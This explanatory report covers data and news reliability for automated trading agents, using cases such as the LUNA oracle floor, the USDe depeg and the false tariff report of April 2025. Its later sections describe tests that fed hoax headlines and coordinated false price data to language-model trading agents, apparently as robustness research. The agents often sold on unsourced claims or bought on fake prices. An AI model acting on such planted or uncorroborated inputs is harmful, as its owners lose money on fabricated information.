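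The agent's record of its own orders can also become stale during an outage. When the Intercontinental Exchange closed some futures markets because of a technical fault on 25 November 2026, all unexecuted orders in those markets stopped working and traders had to reactivate them, according to the notice in Pingoru's *Intercontinental Exchange* (2026). In a 2013 outage, Nasdaq instead kept unexecuted orders active. After any outage, an agent should request a list of its live orders before assuming a protective order is still in place.

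### The LUNA price floor of May 2022

The cryptocurrency LUNA fell from almost $120 to a fraction of a cent in just over a month. Venus, a lending service run by programs on a blockchain, let users deposit LUNA as collateral and borrow other tokens against it. These programs can't read outside prices directly, so Venus relied on an oracle, a service that copies those prices onto the blockchain. Its oracle provider, Chainlink, supplied a price feed with a built-in minimum of $0.10 for LUNA, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*.

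According to Venus Protocol, Chainlink suspended its LUNA price feed at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, when the feed hit its price floor. Venus's lending market kept running. When the Venus team noticed the difference four hours later, LUNA was trading at about $0.01. Anyone could buy LUNA at that price, deposit it at more than ten times its market value, borrow against it and never repay the loan.

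Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, which Venus valued at over $24 million, and borrowed about $13.5 million, according to an early statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. At a cent each, the deposit was worth $2.3 million, about $11 million less than the loan, and that gap probably explains the figure in the headline. Venus later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million. It paused the service at about 15:15 UTC, nearly six hours after the feed stopped. Blizz Finance, another lender, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

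An age check could have stopped new loans hours earlier if its limit had been short enough. Chainlink feeds publish a new price when the market has moved by more than a set percentage, or when a maximum interval, the heartbeat, has passed. Chainlink's *XVS / USD* page, for Venus's own token, lists a threshold of 0.3%. At that threshold, a steady fall from $0.107 to $0.01 should produce about 790 updates, so even a few minutes of silence would have been suspicious. But if an operator used the heartbeat as the age limit and the heartbeat was a full day, the stale price would have passed the check for the entire six hours.

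Age checks also fail if an oracle keeps publishing its minimum price with new timestamps. The agent needs to know the feed's limits and treat a price at a $0.10 floor as "$0.10 or less". A price floor can protect users from a false low price, but it did harm here because the low price was real.

Venus promised alerts for silent feeds, a fallback feed, and an automatic pause for any market without a fallback. In the meantime, it deliberately set its LUNA price to zero, which was also incorrect, to restrict accounts that held the token.

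An age check would not have caught a more recent oracle failure, because the prices were new but wrong. On 4 September 2026, an oracle called Pragma briefly sent incorrect prices to the lending service Vesu, which led to the forced liquidation of 47 loans and affected about $3 million in collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). An agent would have needed another source to detect the error.

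## Conflicting sources

With two feeds, an agent can notice a disagreement but can't tell which feed is wrong. A third feed can often show which one is wrong. Suppose three feeds show a stock at $40.00, $40.02 and $20.00. The mean is $33.34, which none of them shows. The median, or middle value, is $40.00, and it would still be $40.00 if the third feed showed two cents.

The median of 2f+1 independent feeds lies between the lowest and highest sound prices even if f feeds are faulty, whatever prices the faulty feeds show. For example, if two of five feeds are faulty, three are sound. If the median were lower than every sound price, three prices would be above it, but only two of the five can be. The same argument shows that the median cannot be higher than every sound price.

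If one of three feeds stops and the agent drops it, the agent can no longer use a majority vote to tell which feed is wrong when the remaining two disagree. Its program should therefore set a minimum number of live feeds for trading.

An agent should count sources that copy the same upstream feed as one source. In the Nasdaq test-price case, if Google, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg all showed Amazon at $123.47 while FactSet and Nasdaq's own website were correct, the median of the five prices was $123.47. If the first three count as one source, the median of the resulting three prices is Amazon's true price of about $950.

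### Sources that share some of their errors

Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two brokers may use different data vendors that both rely on the same consolidated feed. The effective number of sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source's error has variance s², the average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Correlation raises this to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the effective number is how many independent sources would give the same variance.

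| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Five sources with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent sources, and adding 95 more would raise that to only about 1.7. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so replacing one source with a less correlated one usually helps more than adding several similar ones.

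The same problem affects an agent that polls several language models. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7.

The formula applies to averages, but a median fails when most of the feeds are wrong at the same time. If three independent feeds are each faulty 1% of the time, at least two are faulty at once about 0.03% of the time. If two of them share a vendor that causes all their faults, both fail at once, and the figure rises to 1%, more than 30 times as high.

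An operator who measures the correlation between source failures on quiet days will probably underestimate it. White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, reports that during the crash of 10 October 2025, customers of Coinbase, Kraken and Robinhood had trouble trading, and OKX, Bitget and MEXC had outages, delays or inaccurate prices. An agent that compared prices across exchanges would have lost some of its sources during the crash, when it needed them.

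### When the minority feed is right

A median is slow to register a real crash. Suppose a stock falls from $40 to $20, and three feeds show the fall after 0.1 seconds, one second and 15 seconds. The median stays near $40 until the second feed updates, at one second. With five feeds, it would stay there until the third fastest updated.

Event times can often show whether the other feeds disagree. Suppose the $20 trade happened at 10:00:00.0, and the latest tick on each of the other feeds dates from 9:59:59. Those ticks don't contradict the trade, because they describe the market before it. A quote of $40 with an event time of 10:00:00.5 would be evidence against it. The agent should therefore leave a feed out of the vote until that feed sends a tick newer than the disputed one.

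This doesn't work if the API gives only response times. The operator can still record, for each feed, how often the others followed when it moved first. If the others followed in 90 of the last 100 cases, the lone feed is probably right, though a record from quiet markets may mislead in a crash.

An exchange's own notice is sometimes a better source than any price feed. In the first minutes of the CME outage, an agent that gave equal weight to the exchange's email and to each screen where prices were still moving would have reached the wrong conclusion, because the screens outnumbered the email.

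### USDe on Binance, 10 October 2025

Sources can also disagree because the price really differs between venues. USDe is a crypto token meant to trade at one dollar. Its issuer, Ethena, backs it with crypto assets and offsets their price risk with short futures positions, as Ved explains in *The Great De-Leveraging*.

At 20:50 UTC on 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, between 21:42 and 21:51, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Ved puts the Binance low at $0.67 and gives prices of about $0.94 on Bybit and $0.99 on Curve. AMBCrypto reported that USDe fell only 0.8% on Kraken.

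If we take $0.65 as Binance's price, the mean of these four prices is about $0.89 and the median (the average of the middle two) is $0.965. The median is the better estimate of what USDe was worth, because Ethena was still redeeming the token normally.

But people did sell USDe at $0.65. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market prices, so the fall triggered forced sales of their positions. An agent that had borrowed against USDe on Binance could have calculated the median correctly and still lost its position. It therefore needs to track both the median, as an estimate of value, and the price its exchange uses to decide when to liquidate.

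Normally traders would close such a price gap by buying on Binance and selling elsewhere. The Defiant quotes Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly as saying that market makers couldn't do this because Binance's APIs were failing and deposits and withdrawals had stopped working. *Regulating Stablecoins* (Yoon, 2026) explains that stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, also lack the market-wide arrangements that keep share prices aligned across exchanges.

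The parties disagree about who was at fault. Ethena's founder, Guy Young, said that USDe's price had diverged at a single venue. Binance acknowledged "technical issues", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), but denied that the fall in USDe had started the crash. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), it said the wider market reached its low at 21:20–21:21, about 15 minutes before the severe fall in USDe.

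In a later account reported by Cryptonewz (2026), Binance said that thin trading and slow rebalancing between venues had given its local prices too much influence on its index from 21:36 to 22:15. It said about 75% of the day's liquidations happened before then. That supports Binance's claim about what started the crash, but by that figure, about a quarter of the liquidations happened while the index was wrong or afterwards.

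Binance then added the tokens' redemption values to its index and gave USDe a soft price floor. Galaxy, which discloses a financial interest in Binance, objects that this only replaces one risk with another. If the issuer really fails, a price tied to redemption value will be too high, as LUNA's price floor was.

Evidence from two stablecoins supports this objection. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC fell to about $0.88, and the lending service Aave followed the market price, according to *When the Peg Breaks* (2026). Aave liquidated borrowers at the low price and was left with about $300,000 of bad debt. When another stablecoin, USR, lost its value in March 2026, oracles kept reporting its price as one dollar. Lenders couldn't liquidate any loans, and depositors lost $8.55 million.

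The price on an exchange can also reflect how much traders trust that exchange. In the October crash, bitcoin at one point cost nearly 5% more on Coinbase than on Binance. The bitcoin investment firm NYDIG attributes the gap to growing concern about the stability of offshore markets. If traders fear that an exchange will block withdrawals, they may accept less for a token held there. An agent that treated the lower Binance price only as a bargain would have missed that risk.

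### The false tariff report of 7 April 2025

When news reports conflict, an agent has to work out how many people had independent grounds for each claim, because it can't take the median of the reports. Several well-known outlets may all be relying on the same source.

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces what happened next:

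| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,100 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with over 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the claim |
| Soon after | CNBC puts it on screen, and Reuters publishes a headline citing CNBC |

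The S&P 500 rose more than 7% on a false report that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause, then lost nearly all of that gain (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). It finished the day down only 0.2% (Axios, 2025, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*). Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, but no one has shown that there was such a plan on the Monday morning. Czopek searched Google and a news database and found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*).

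An agent that required two reputable outlets would have accepted the claim once Reuters published it. But Reuters later said it had drawn its story from a CNBC headline, so the two outlets were only one source. If the agent had read the attribution, it could have counted them as one. It would have had more trouble tracing CNBC's report, because NPR found that CNBC wouldn't say where it got the information.

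The rising market wasn't independent evidence either. CNBC said it had aired the claim while "chasing the news of the market moves", according to Fox Business' *CNBC issues on-air correction after pushing viral falsehood about Trump tariff 'pause'*. The price rise helped spread the report, which then pushed prices up further, so an agent that treated the two as confirming each other would have counted the same rumour twice.

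The timing is also puzzling. NPR describes a $2.4 trillion swing between 10:08 and 10:18, but the first known post appeared at 10:11. Hammer Capital claimed to be passing on information from trading desks, so the rumour may have circulated privately first, or prices may have started to rise for some other reason.

The best check was the original interview, which had been public for more than an hour and a half. A language-model agent with access to a transcript could have compared Hassett's words with the headline in seconds. Tracing a claim to its origin in this way is called provenance. Corroboration requires a second, independent source to support the claim. An agent needs provenance to establish corroboration, because otherwise it can't tell an independent source from a copy.

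### How three language models responded to headlines

Wang and Saxena tested whether language models make such distinctions without special instructions. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash market snapshots and asked each model for a single order to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot showed recent one-minute prices for Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes.

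Half the snapshots also contained an unsourced headline reporting that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts. The combinations produced 108 snapshots, and each model received each one three times.

Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them, even when the price had just risen 6%, which should raise some doubt about a report of serious trouble. Almost every sale was of the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it already had a loss, and Gemini often bought shares after a fall if it had only just opened its position.

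The result doesn't seem to depend on particular wording. In a smaller test of DeepSeek and Luna, Wang and Saxena replaced the headline with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation, and also tried a prompt in the style of a multi-role trading system. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination, and Luna in at least 20.

The report of an SEC investigation had no named source, but in most cases the models sold everything when they could have held. Selling isn't necessarily a mistake, since an investigation would be bad news if the report were true. The models also had no way to search for a second source.

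Wang and Saxena then replayed four real hoaxes, some with small changes. Each model made 162 decisions on each hoax. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | How it originally spread | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Press-release wire service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press (AP) tweet, 2013 | Hacked news account | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
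| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Fake verified accounts | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | Fake verified account | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The AP figures are for a version with President Obama's name removed, because Gemini appeared to remember the original hoax.

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and 307 of those replies included a statement that the claim needed confirmation. So at least one model can flag the need for corroboration without being told to. But Luna didn't do so reliably. It sold every time on the fake press release and usually sold on the SEC headline, which had no source. Perhaps dramatic breaking news triggers more caution in the model than ordinary-looking company news, but the test can't confirm that.

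Wang and Saxena point out that all four hoaxes would probably pass a check of the source label alone. The AP tweet came from AP's account, the press release came through a wire service, and the accounts behind the other two carried verification marks.

A better check has to examine the claim itself. The agent could check a press release against regulatory filings or statements on the company's own site, and a report of an explosion against reports from other organizations with their own witnesses. None of the 15 published trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed is described as both tracking where a report came from and requiring a second source before acting on it.

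### What the TradeTrap agents did with false data

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) examines how false news affects an account over time, rather than in a single decision. Language-model agents traded through a replay of October 2025. Each started with $5,000 and could choose from about 100 large Nasdaq stocks. One type, which the paper calls adaptive, chose which tools to use and when.

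| Adaptive agent | Return for the month | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share of the account in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39% |
| Clean news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 80% |
| False news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77% |

Clean news raised the agent's return, but it also led the agent to put up to four-fifths of its money into one stock. When the news was false, the agent made nearly as large a bet and earned less than it had with no added news. The prices in this test were genuine, so the agent had accurate evidence that could have contradicted the false stories.

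A second type of agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% when given false news and never put more than 19% of its account in one stock. Yan and colleagues call this close to its clean result, but their other tests give clean returns of only about 1% for this type of agent, so it's hard to say how the false news affected its returns. The smaller positions seem useful because they limit the damage from any one false story.

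In another test, the adaptive agent's price and social-media tools gave it false but mutually consistent data. On 22 October, Microsoft appeared to fall 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent treated this as a discount and spent most of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the prices appeared to return to $520.54 and $258.45, and the agent sold everything to lock in gains of about $3,000 that had not been available in the real market.

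The agent cited social-media posts to explain its decision to sell, but it never seems to have questioned the prices. An independent quote would have shown immediately that the fall was false. The agreement between the two tools did not confirm the fall, because their errors were coordinated.

On 24 October, the agent's log still listed the nine Apple shares the agent had sold the day before, and the agent decided to keep holding them. Its beliefs conflicted with its own trading record. Ordinary code could have prevented this by taking the current holdings from the broker's records before each decision, but that would not have corrected the false prices.

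These experiments are limited to one month and small accounts, and they leave out trading fees and the effect of orders on prices. The clean-news agent's volatility was about 30% a year, so a typical month's return could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Chance could therefore account for much of the 6.3-point gap between clean and false news. The record of the agent's actions on 22–24 October is more informative because it shows the specific mistakes.

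### Whether to wait for confirmation

The case for corroboration is that a false report is often disproved within minutes, while a trade based on it usually can't be undone. The tariff confusion lasted less than half an hour, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025), and most of the price swing was over by 10:18. An agent that waited ten minutes would have avoided buying near the top. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, requiring a second source also stopped agents from acting on a fake headline.

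If the report is true, faster traders will sell at the best prices, and the fall may be over by the time a second outlet confirms it. A simple calculation shows when this potential loss justifies selling without waiting for confirmation.

Let p be the probability that the report is true. Let D be the extra loss from waiting if it is true, and C the cost of acting at once if it is false. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Waiting is better when

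p < C / (C + D)

Suppose an agent holds $12,000 of stock, and selling on a false report and buying back later would cost 3%, or $360. If the report is true, an agent fast enough to sell before the price moves might save 8%, or $960, by not waiting. Such an agent should sell at once if the report is more than 27% likely to be true.

If a language-model agent has already taken four minutes to decide and the report is true, faster traders have probably caused most of the fall. Waiting longer would then add a loss of perhaps only 1%, or $120, so the agent should act at once only if the report is at least 75% likely to be true. The agent's slowness is therefore a reason to wait for confirmation.

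These figures are invented, and different ones could change the answer. If bad news spreads slowly, or a stock has so few buyers that its price keeps falling for an hour, D may be large even for a slow agent. An operator could estimate both costs from past reports, true and false, and use them to set how long the agent waits. Fast market makers can also cancel their waiting orders as soon as a report appears, so that nobody can trade against them at outdated prices, and decide afterwards whether to believe it.

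## Exchange pauses, cancelled trades and required controls

An agent that doubts a price can also check how the exchange responds. Exchanges pause trading when prices move too far too quickly, and they sometimes cancel trades afterwards. Both actions follow published rules, so an operator can work out in advance how much a pause or cancellation reveals about the price.

### Price bands for single stocks

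US exchanges drew up the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) system for single stocks after the crash of 6 May 2010. It sets a lower and an upper price band for each stock and is designed to prevent trades outside them. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the bands are calculated from a reference price, which is the mean price of the stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the bands are 5% either side of the reference price in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and some heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and Tier 1 bands double for the last 25 minutes of the trading day. The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and don't cover options.

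If the $40 stock from the earlier example is in Tier 1, its bands are $38 and $42. Suppose heavy selling uses up the bids until the cheapest seller is asking $38. The stock is now in a limit state. If nobody buys those shares and the seller doesn't cancel within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and then normally restarts with an auction.

The agent can quickly check the $20 tick against these bands. During regular hours, a trade at $20 should be impossible when the lower band is $38, so the tick is probably an error unless the stock has just reopened after a pause, the rules exempt this kind of trade, or the bands are wrong.

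The bands also move, because the processor updates the reference price after 30 seconds if the new mean differs from the old one by at least 1%. If half the trades in the last five minutes were at $40.00 and half at $38.50, the mean is $39.25 and the lower band drops to $37.29. A stock can therefore fall steadily without triggering a pause. With evenly spaced trades, a Tier 1 stock that loses 1.5% a minute is never more than about 4.7% below its reference price. It could lose over a third of its value in half an hour without a pause, so an agent shouldn't treat the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

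Stocks and funds entered 97,195 limit states in 2025, and about one in nine led to a trading pause. The roughly 1,000 companies in Tier 1 together had about 0.4 pauses a day, a rate of one pause every ten years for the average company. For Tier 2 companies with shares priced at $3 or more, the rate was one about every seven months. A pause in Microsoft is therefore a much stronger sign that something unusual has happened than a pause in a small company.

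### Market-wide stops and futures pauses

A separate rule stops trading in all US stocks. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither pause applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The index reached the 7% level on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

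CME's stock-index futures follow the same three levels during the day and can move at most 7% in either direction overnight. CME also briefly pauses a contract if its price moves too far too quickly. As with LUNA's price floor, the true price may be lower than the one shown when a future is at its 7% lower limit, so an agent should read that price as "down 7% or more".

| Message | What the agent learns | What it still doesn't know |
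|---|---|---|
| Limit state | The best bid or ask has reached a band | Whether a pause will follow |
| Single-stock pause | The stock stayed at its band for 15 seconds | Whether the cause was news, a mistaken order or a faulty band |
| Market-wide stop | The S&P 500 has fallen by at least 7% | Where prices will reopen |
| Futures pause or limit | Futures moved quickly or reached the day's limit | The price at which futures would trade freely |
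| Cancelled trade | That trade no longer counts | Whether similar trades will stand |

A pause confirms that the exchange registered a large move, but it doesn't show that the price was false. A corrupted digit at the agent's data vendor can't pause a stock on the exchange, so a pause makes that kind of error much less likely. The pause does little to distinguish a mistaken order from a true revaluation. An agent also has to read the status message, because a paused stock is hard to tell from a frozen feed by prices alone.

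### What protects overnight trading

The exchanges made no substantive changes to Limit Up-Limit Down in 2025. The main change in 2026 came with longer trading hours. NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges were due to launch overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on Sunday 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. An analyst at J.P. Morgan Asset Management warned of wider spreads and larger short-term moves.

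In August, the SEC approved overnight bands based on two prices, the official close and the last standard-size trade as of 7:45 p.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. Both stay fixed all night. Suppose the $40 stock closes at $40, publishes poor results and trades at $36 by 7:45 p.m. Its overnight bands are $28.80 and $48, compared with $38 and $42 during the day.

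Trading doesn't pause automatically when a price reaches an overnight band. The listing exchange can choose to halt the stock, but trading then can't resume before 4 a.m. An agent that buys at 9:30 p.m. could therefore be unable to sell for more than six hours.

No bands apply between 4 a.m., when the overnight bands end, and 9:30 a.m., when the daytime bands begin, or during the evening session from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The exchanges chose 4 a.m. so that prices could react freely to company news before the market opens. An agent therefore can't use the band test to detect a false tick in the hours when companies often publish their results.

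### When an exchange can cancel a trade

US stock exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from a reference price. The NYSE's Rule 7.10, which other exchanges largely share, sets the threshold at 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above that. The thresholds double outside regular hours. A member firm has to request the cancellation, normally within 30 minutes of the trade, so an agent's owner depends on the broker to act quickly. Nasdaq applies its clearly erroneous rules overnight too, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*.

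During regular hours, these thresholds matter less than they seem to, because an exchange generally can't cancel a trade made within the price bands if the bands were in force and published at the time (Galik, 2024, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*). Suppose an agent sells 300 shares at $38.10 in a brief plunge that stays inside the bands, and the price is back at $40 a minute later. The sale stands, and the owner has lost $570.

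An exchange can also bar its members from asking for a review of trades in a reopening auction. The SEC (2017) accepted one such rule after the exchange argued that an auction price might be far from earlier prices but would come from a "measured and transparent process".

Exchanges sometimes cancel a whole batch of trades after a fault of their own. The options exchange MIAX Sapphire (2025) reported that on 3 June 2025 its testing system connected to the live market and sent data into its order-matching engines. The exchange stopped all trading at 11:49 a.m., published an alert at 11:53 and decided to cancel the affected trades. Nobody had traded at the Nasdaq test prices of 2017, but here the test data reached the matching engines. An agent that relied on the alert would have gone four minutes without an explanation for the halt.

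### Berkshire Hathaway, 3 June 2024

On the morning of 3 June 2024, the processor that publishes the consolidated feed for NYSE-listed stocks was introducing new software. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway cost more than $600,000 each, but at around 9:50 a.m. about a dozen trades in them went through at $185.10 (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024, *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*).

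The fault was in the price bands. According to NYSE alerts quoted in FTF News, the processor had published erroneous bands, which may have affected 49 stocks that paused that morning. The exchange had to work out which of those pauses were mistakes. An agent couldn't have reliably checked the $185 price against the published band, because both came from the same processor, but it could have calculated its own band. Berkshire is in Tier 2 and had been trading near $622,000, so its lower band should have been about $560,000.

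NYSE cancelled all trades between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. That price is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange seems to have applied its ordinary threshold for expensive stocks.

The cancellation came too late to prevent a second problem. According to Galik, who runs the broker Interactive Brokers, NYSE didn't act on the trades until nearly 4 p.m. The last price on the consolidated feed therefore stayed near $185 throughout a pause of almost two hours. Many retail customers placed market orders, which execute at whatever price is available, apparently hoping to buy at $185. Trading resumed at $648,000 at 11:35:54, and the price reached $741,971.39 within 98 seconds. Some customers bought at the peak, paying about 4,000 times the price on their screens. The price then fell by more than $100,000 within seconds.

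Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel these purchases too. The exchanges refused because the trades were within the bands, which had risen with the price. With a 10% band, a trade at $741,971 requires a reference price of at least $674,500, so the reference price must have risen by over 4% in less than two minutes.

Galik had an interest in the dispute because his customers were among the buyers, and he wanted exchanges to regain the power to cancel such trades. Still, his account shows how an agent could lose money by relying on the last price during a pause. A limit order to buy at $200 would have gone unfilled.

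A cancellation can also leave an agent with a position it didn't intend. If an agent had bought a Berkshire share at $185.10 and sold it when trading resumed, the purchase would have been cancelled later that day while the sale stood, leaving the agent short one share. An agent therefore needs to read cancellation notices and recheck its positions after each one.

### Bitcoin on Kraken, 21 November 2026

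Bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on the crypto exchange Kraken's Canadian-dollar market on 21 November 2026, in the 15 minutes from 08:00 UTC. Cole (2026) puts that at about US$16,900 in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*. *Kraken Upholds Trades After Bitcoin BTC/CAD Flash Crash* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-written summary of a Cointelegraph report, gives a price of about US$57,650 in Kraken's US-dollar market at the time, which makes the discount about 71%.

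Kraken said that its platform had processed orders correctly and that it had found no evidence of a breach. The trades stood. Heavy selling in its Canadian-dollar markets had begun 12 hours earlier, so an agent that compared prices between markets might have had hours of warning.

At the previous day's Bank of Canada rate of C$1.4325 to the US dollar, bitcoin should have cost about C$82,600. Adam Back, chief executive of the bitcoin company Blockstream, suggested that an automated market maker in Kraken's market for US and Canadian dollars had run out of capital, which distorted that exchange rate and then the prices of other assets. Kraken hasn't confirmed this. If Back is right, an agent that converted the price at Kraken's own rate could have concluded that nothing was wrong, and would have needed an outside exchange rate to see the error clearly.

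Kraken had taken a similar position before. In February 2021, the cryptocurrency ether fell to $700 on Kraken, well below its low on rival exchanges, and the company found that its system had "processed orders correctly". Kraken told The Block that it was only matching orders between clients and had offered no refunds, though it gave some customers "retention incentives" (*What caused the ETH flash crash on Kraken?*, 2021). Reversing the trades would have taken the cheap ether from the clients who bought it.

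The size of the price error doesn't determine whether a trade will stand. NYSE cancelled Berkshire trades made at a discount of more than 99%, but purchases at 19% above the morning's price stood, and so did bitcoin sales at a 71% discount. The outcome depended on each venue's rules and on what had gone wrong. An agent should therefore assume that any trade it makes will stand, and its operator should ignore the chance of cancellation when estimating the expected cost of a bad trade.

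### Evidence for and against pauses

A pause gives buyers time to find out why a price has fallen and to place new bids. It also helps slow agents if it lasts long enough. A five-minute pause gives TradingAgents just enough time for one decision, but a futures pause of a few seconds is too short to help it.

The main argument against pauses is that traders may rush to sell before one begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" in a market of pessimistic investors and optimistic ones, who borrow to buy more stock. Nobody can trade during a pause, so holding stock with borrowed money becomes too risky. The optimists have to sell before the pause, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so prices fall and become more volatile as they near the threshold that triggers a pause, which makes a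 pause more likely.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit the first limit soon after opening and the second within minutes of resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode doesn't show how much of the fall the rule caused.

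In the model, trading doesn't resume after the stop, so the stop resembles the 20% market-wide rule more than a five-minute pause in one stock, where the incentive to sell early should be weaker. But an agent instructed to sell everything before trading stops would behave like the model's optimists, and many such agents could help cause the stop.

A pause in one market can also remove information from another. Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered much of the loss. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) found no single cause, but identified a pause in sterling futures trading at CME as one contributing factor. Some firms used the futures price as a reference when quoting prices in the much larger currency market. Without it they pulled back, which left fewer buyers as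 sterling fell.

Currency market makers had good reason to stop quoting when they lost a reference price, but they made the fall worse by all stopping at once. An agent that checks a fund's price against futures prices therefore needs a rule for what to do when futures trading is paused.

### Controls that firms must keep themselves

Exchange rules apply to the whole market, and regulators also require firms to check their own orders. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's agent can't turn them off.

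The rule gives the owner of an agent only limited protection. A broker can spot an order for 300,000 shares from a $12,000 account. But an order to sell 300 shares at $38, placed because of a false headline, would probably pass every check because its size is ordinary and its price is valid. A price check can also fail if the broker compares orders with a bad last price. In the Berkshire case, a sensible bid of $620,000 would have looked far too high compared with the bad last price of $185.

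The EU's RTS 6 is more detailed. It applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade, including those that trade for their own account, but not directly to an ordinary customer with an agent. Each firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It must also limit order prices, order sizes and the number of messages it sends to a venue. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, it must stop until a member of staff allows it to continue. Firms must monitor their trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

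A kill switch cancels orders but doesn't sell what the firm already holds. A language model may be too slow to raise an alert within five seconds, so firms need ordinary code to run these controls. A retail operator could easily copy several of them, and the limit on repeated trades would be especially useful for an agent that keeps buying as a false price falls.

### The Bank of England and faulty AI models

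These controls apply to each firm separately. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) considered what might happen if many AI agents reacted to the same trigger in the same way. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how an agent's design affects herding. Breeden said this work could explore whether agents' goals might include public policy objectives. It could also examine whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if "faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a research question and didn't propose a rule.

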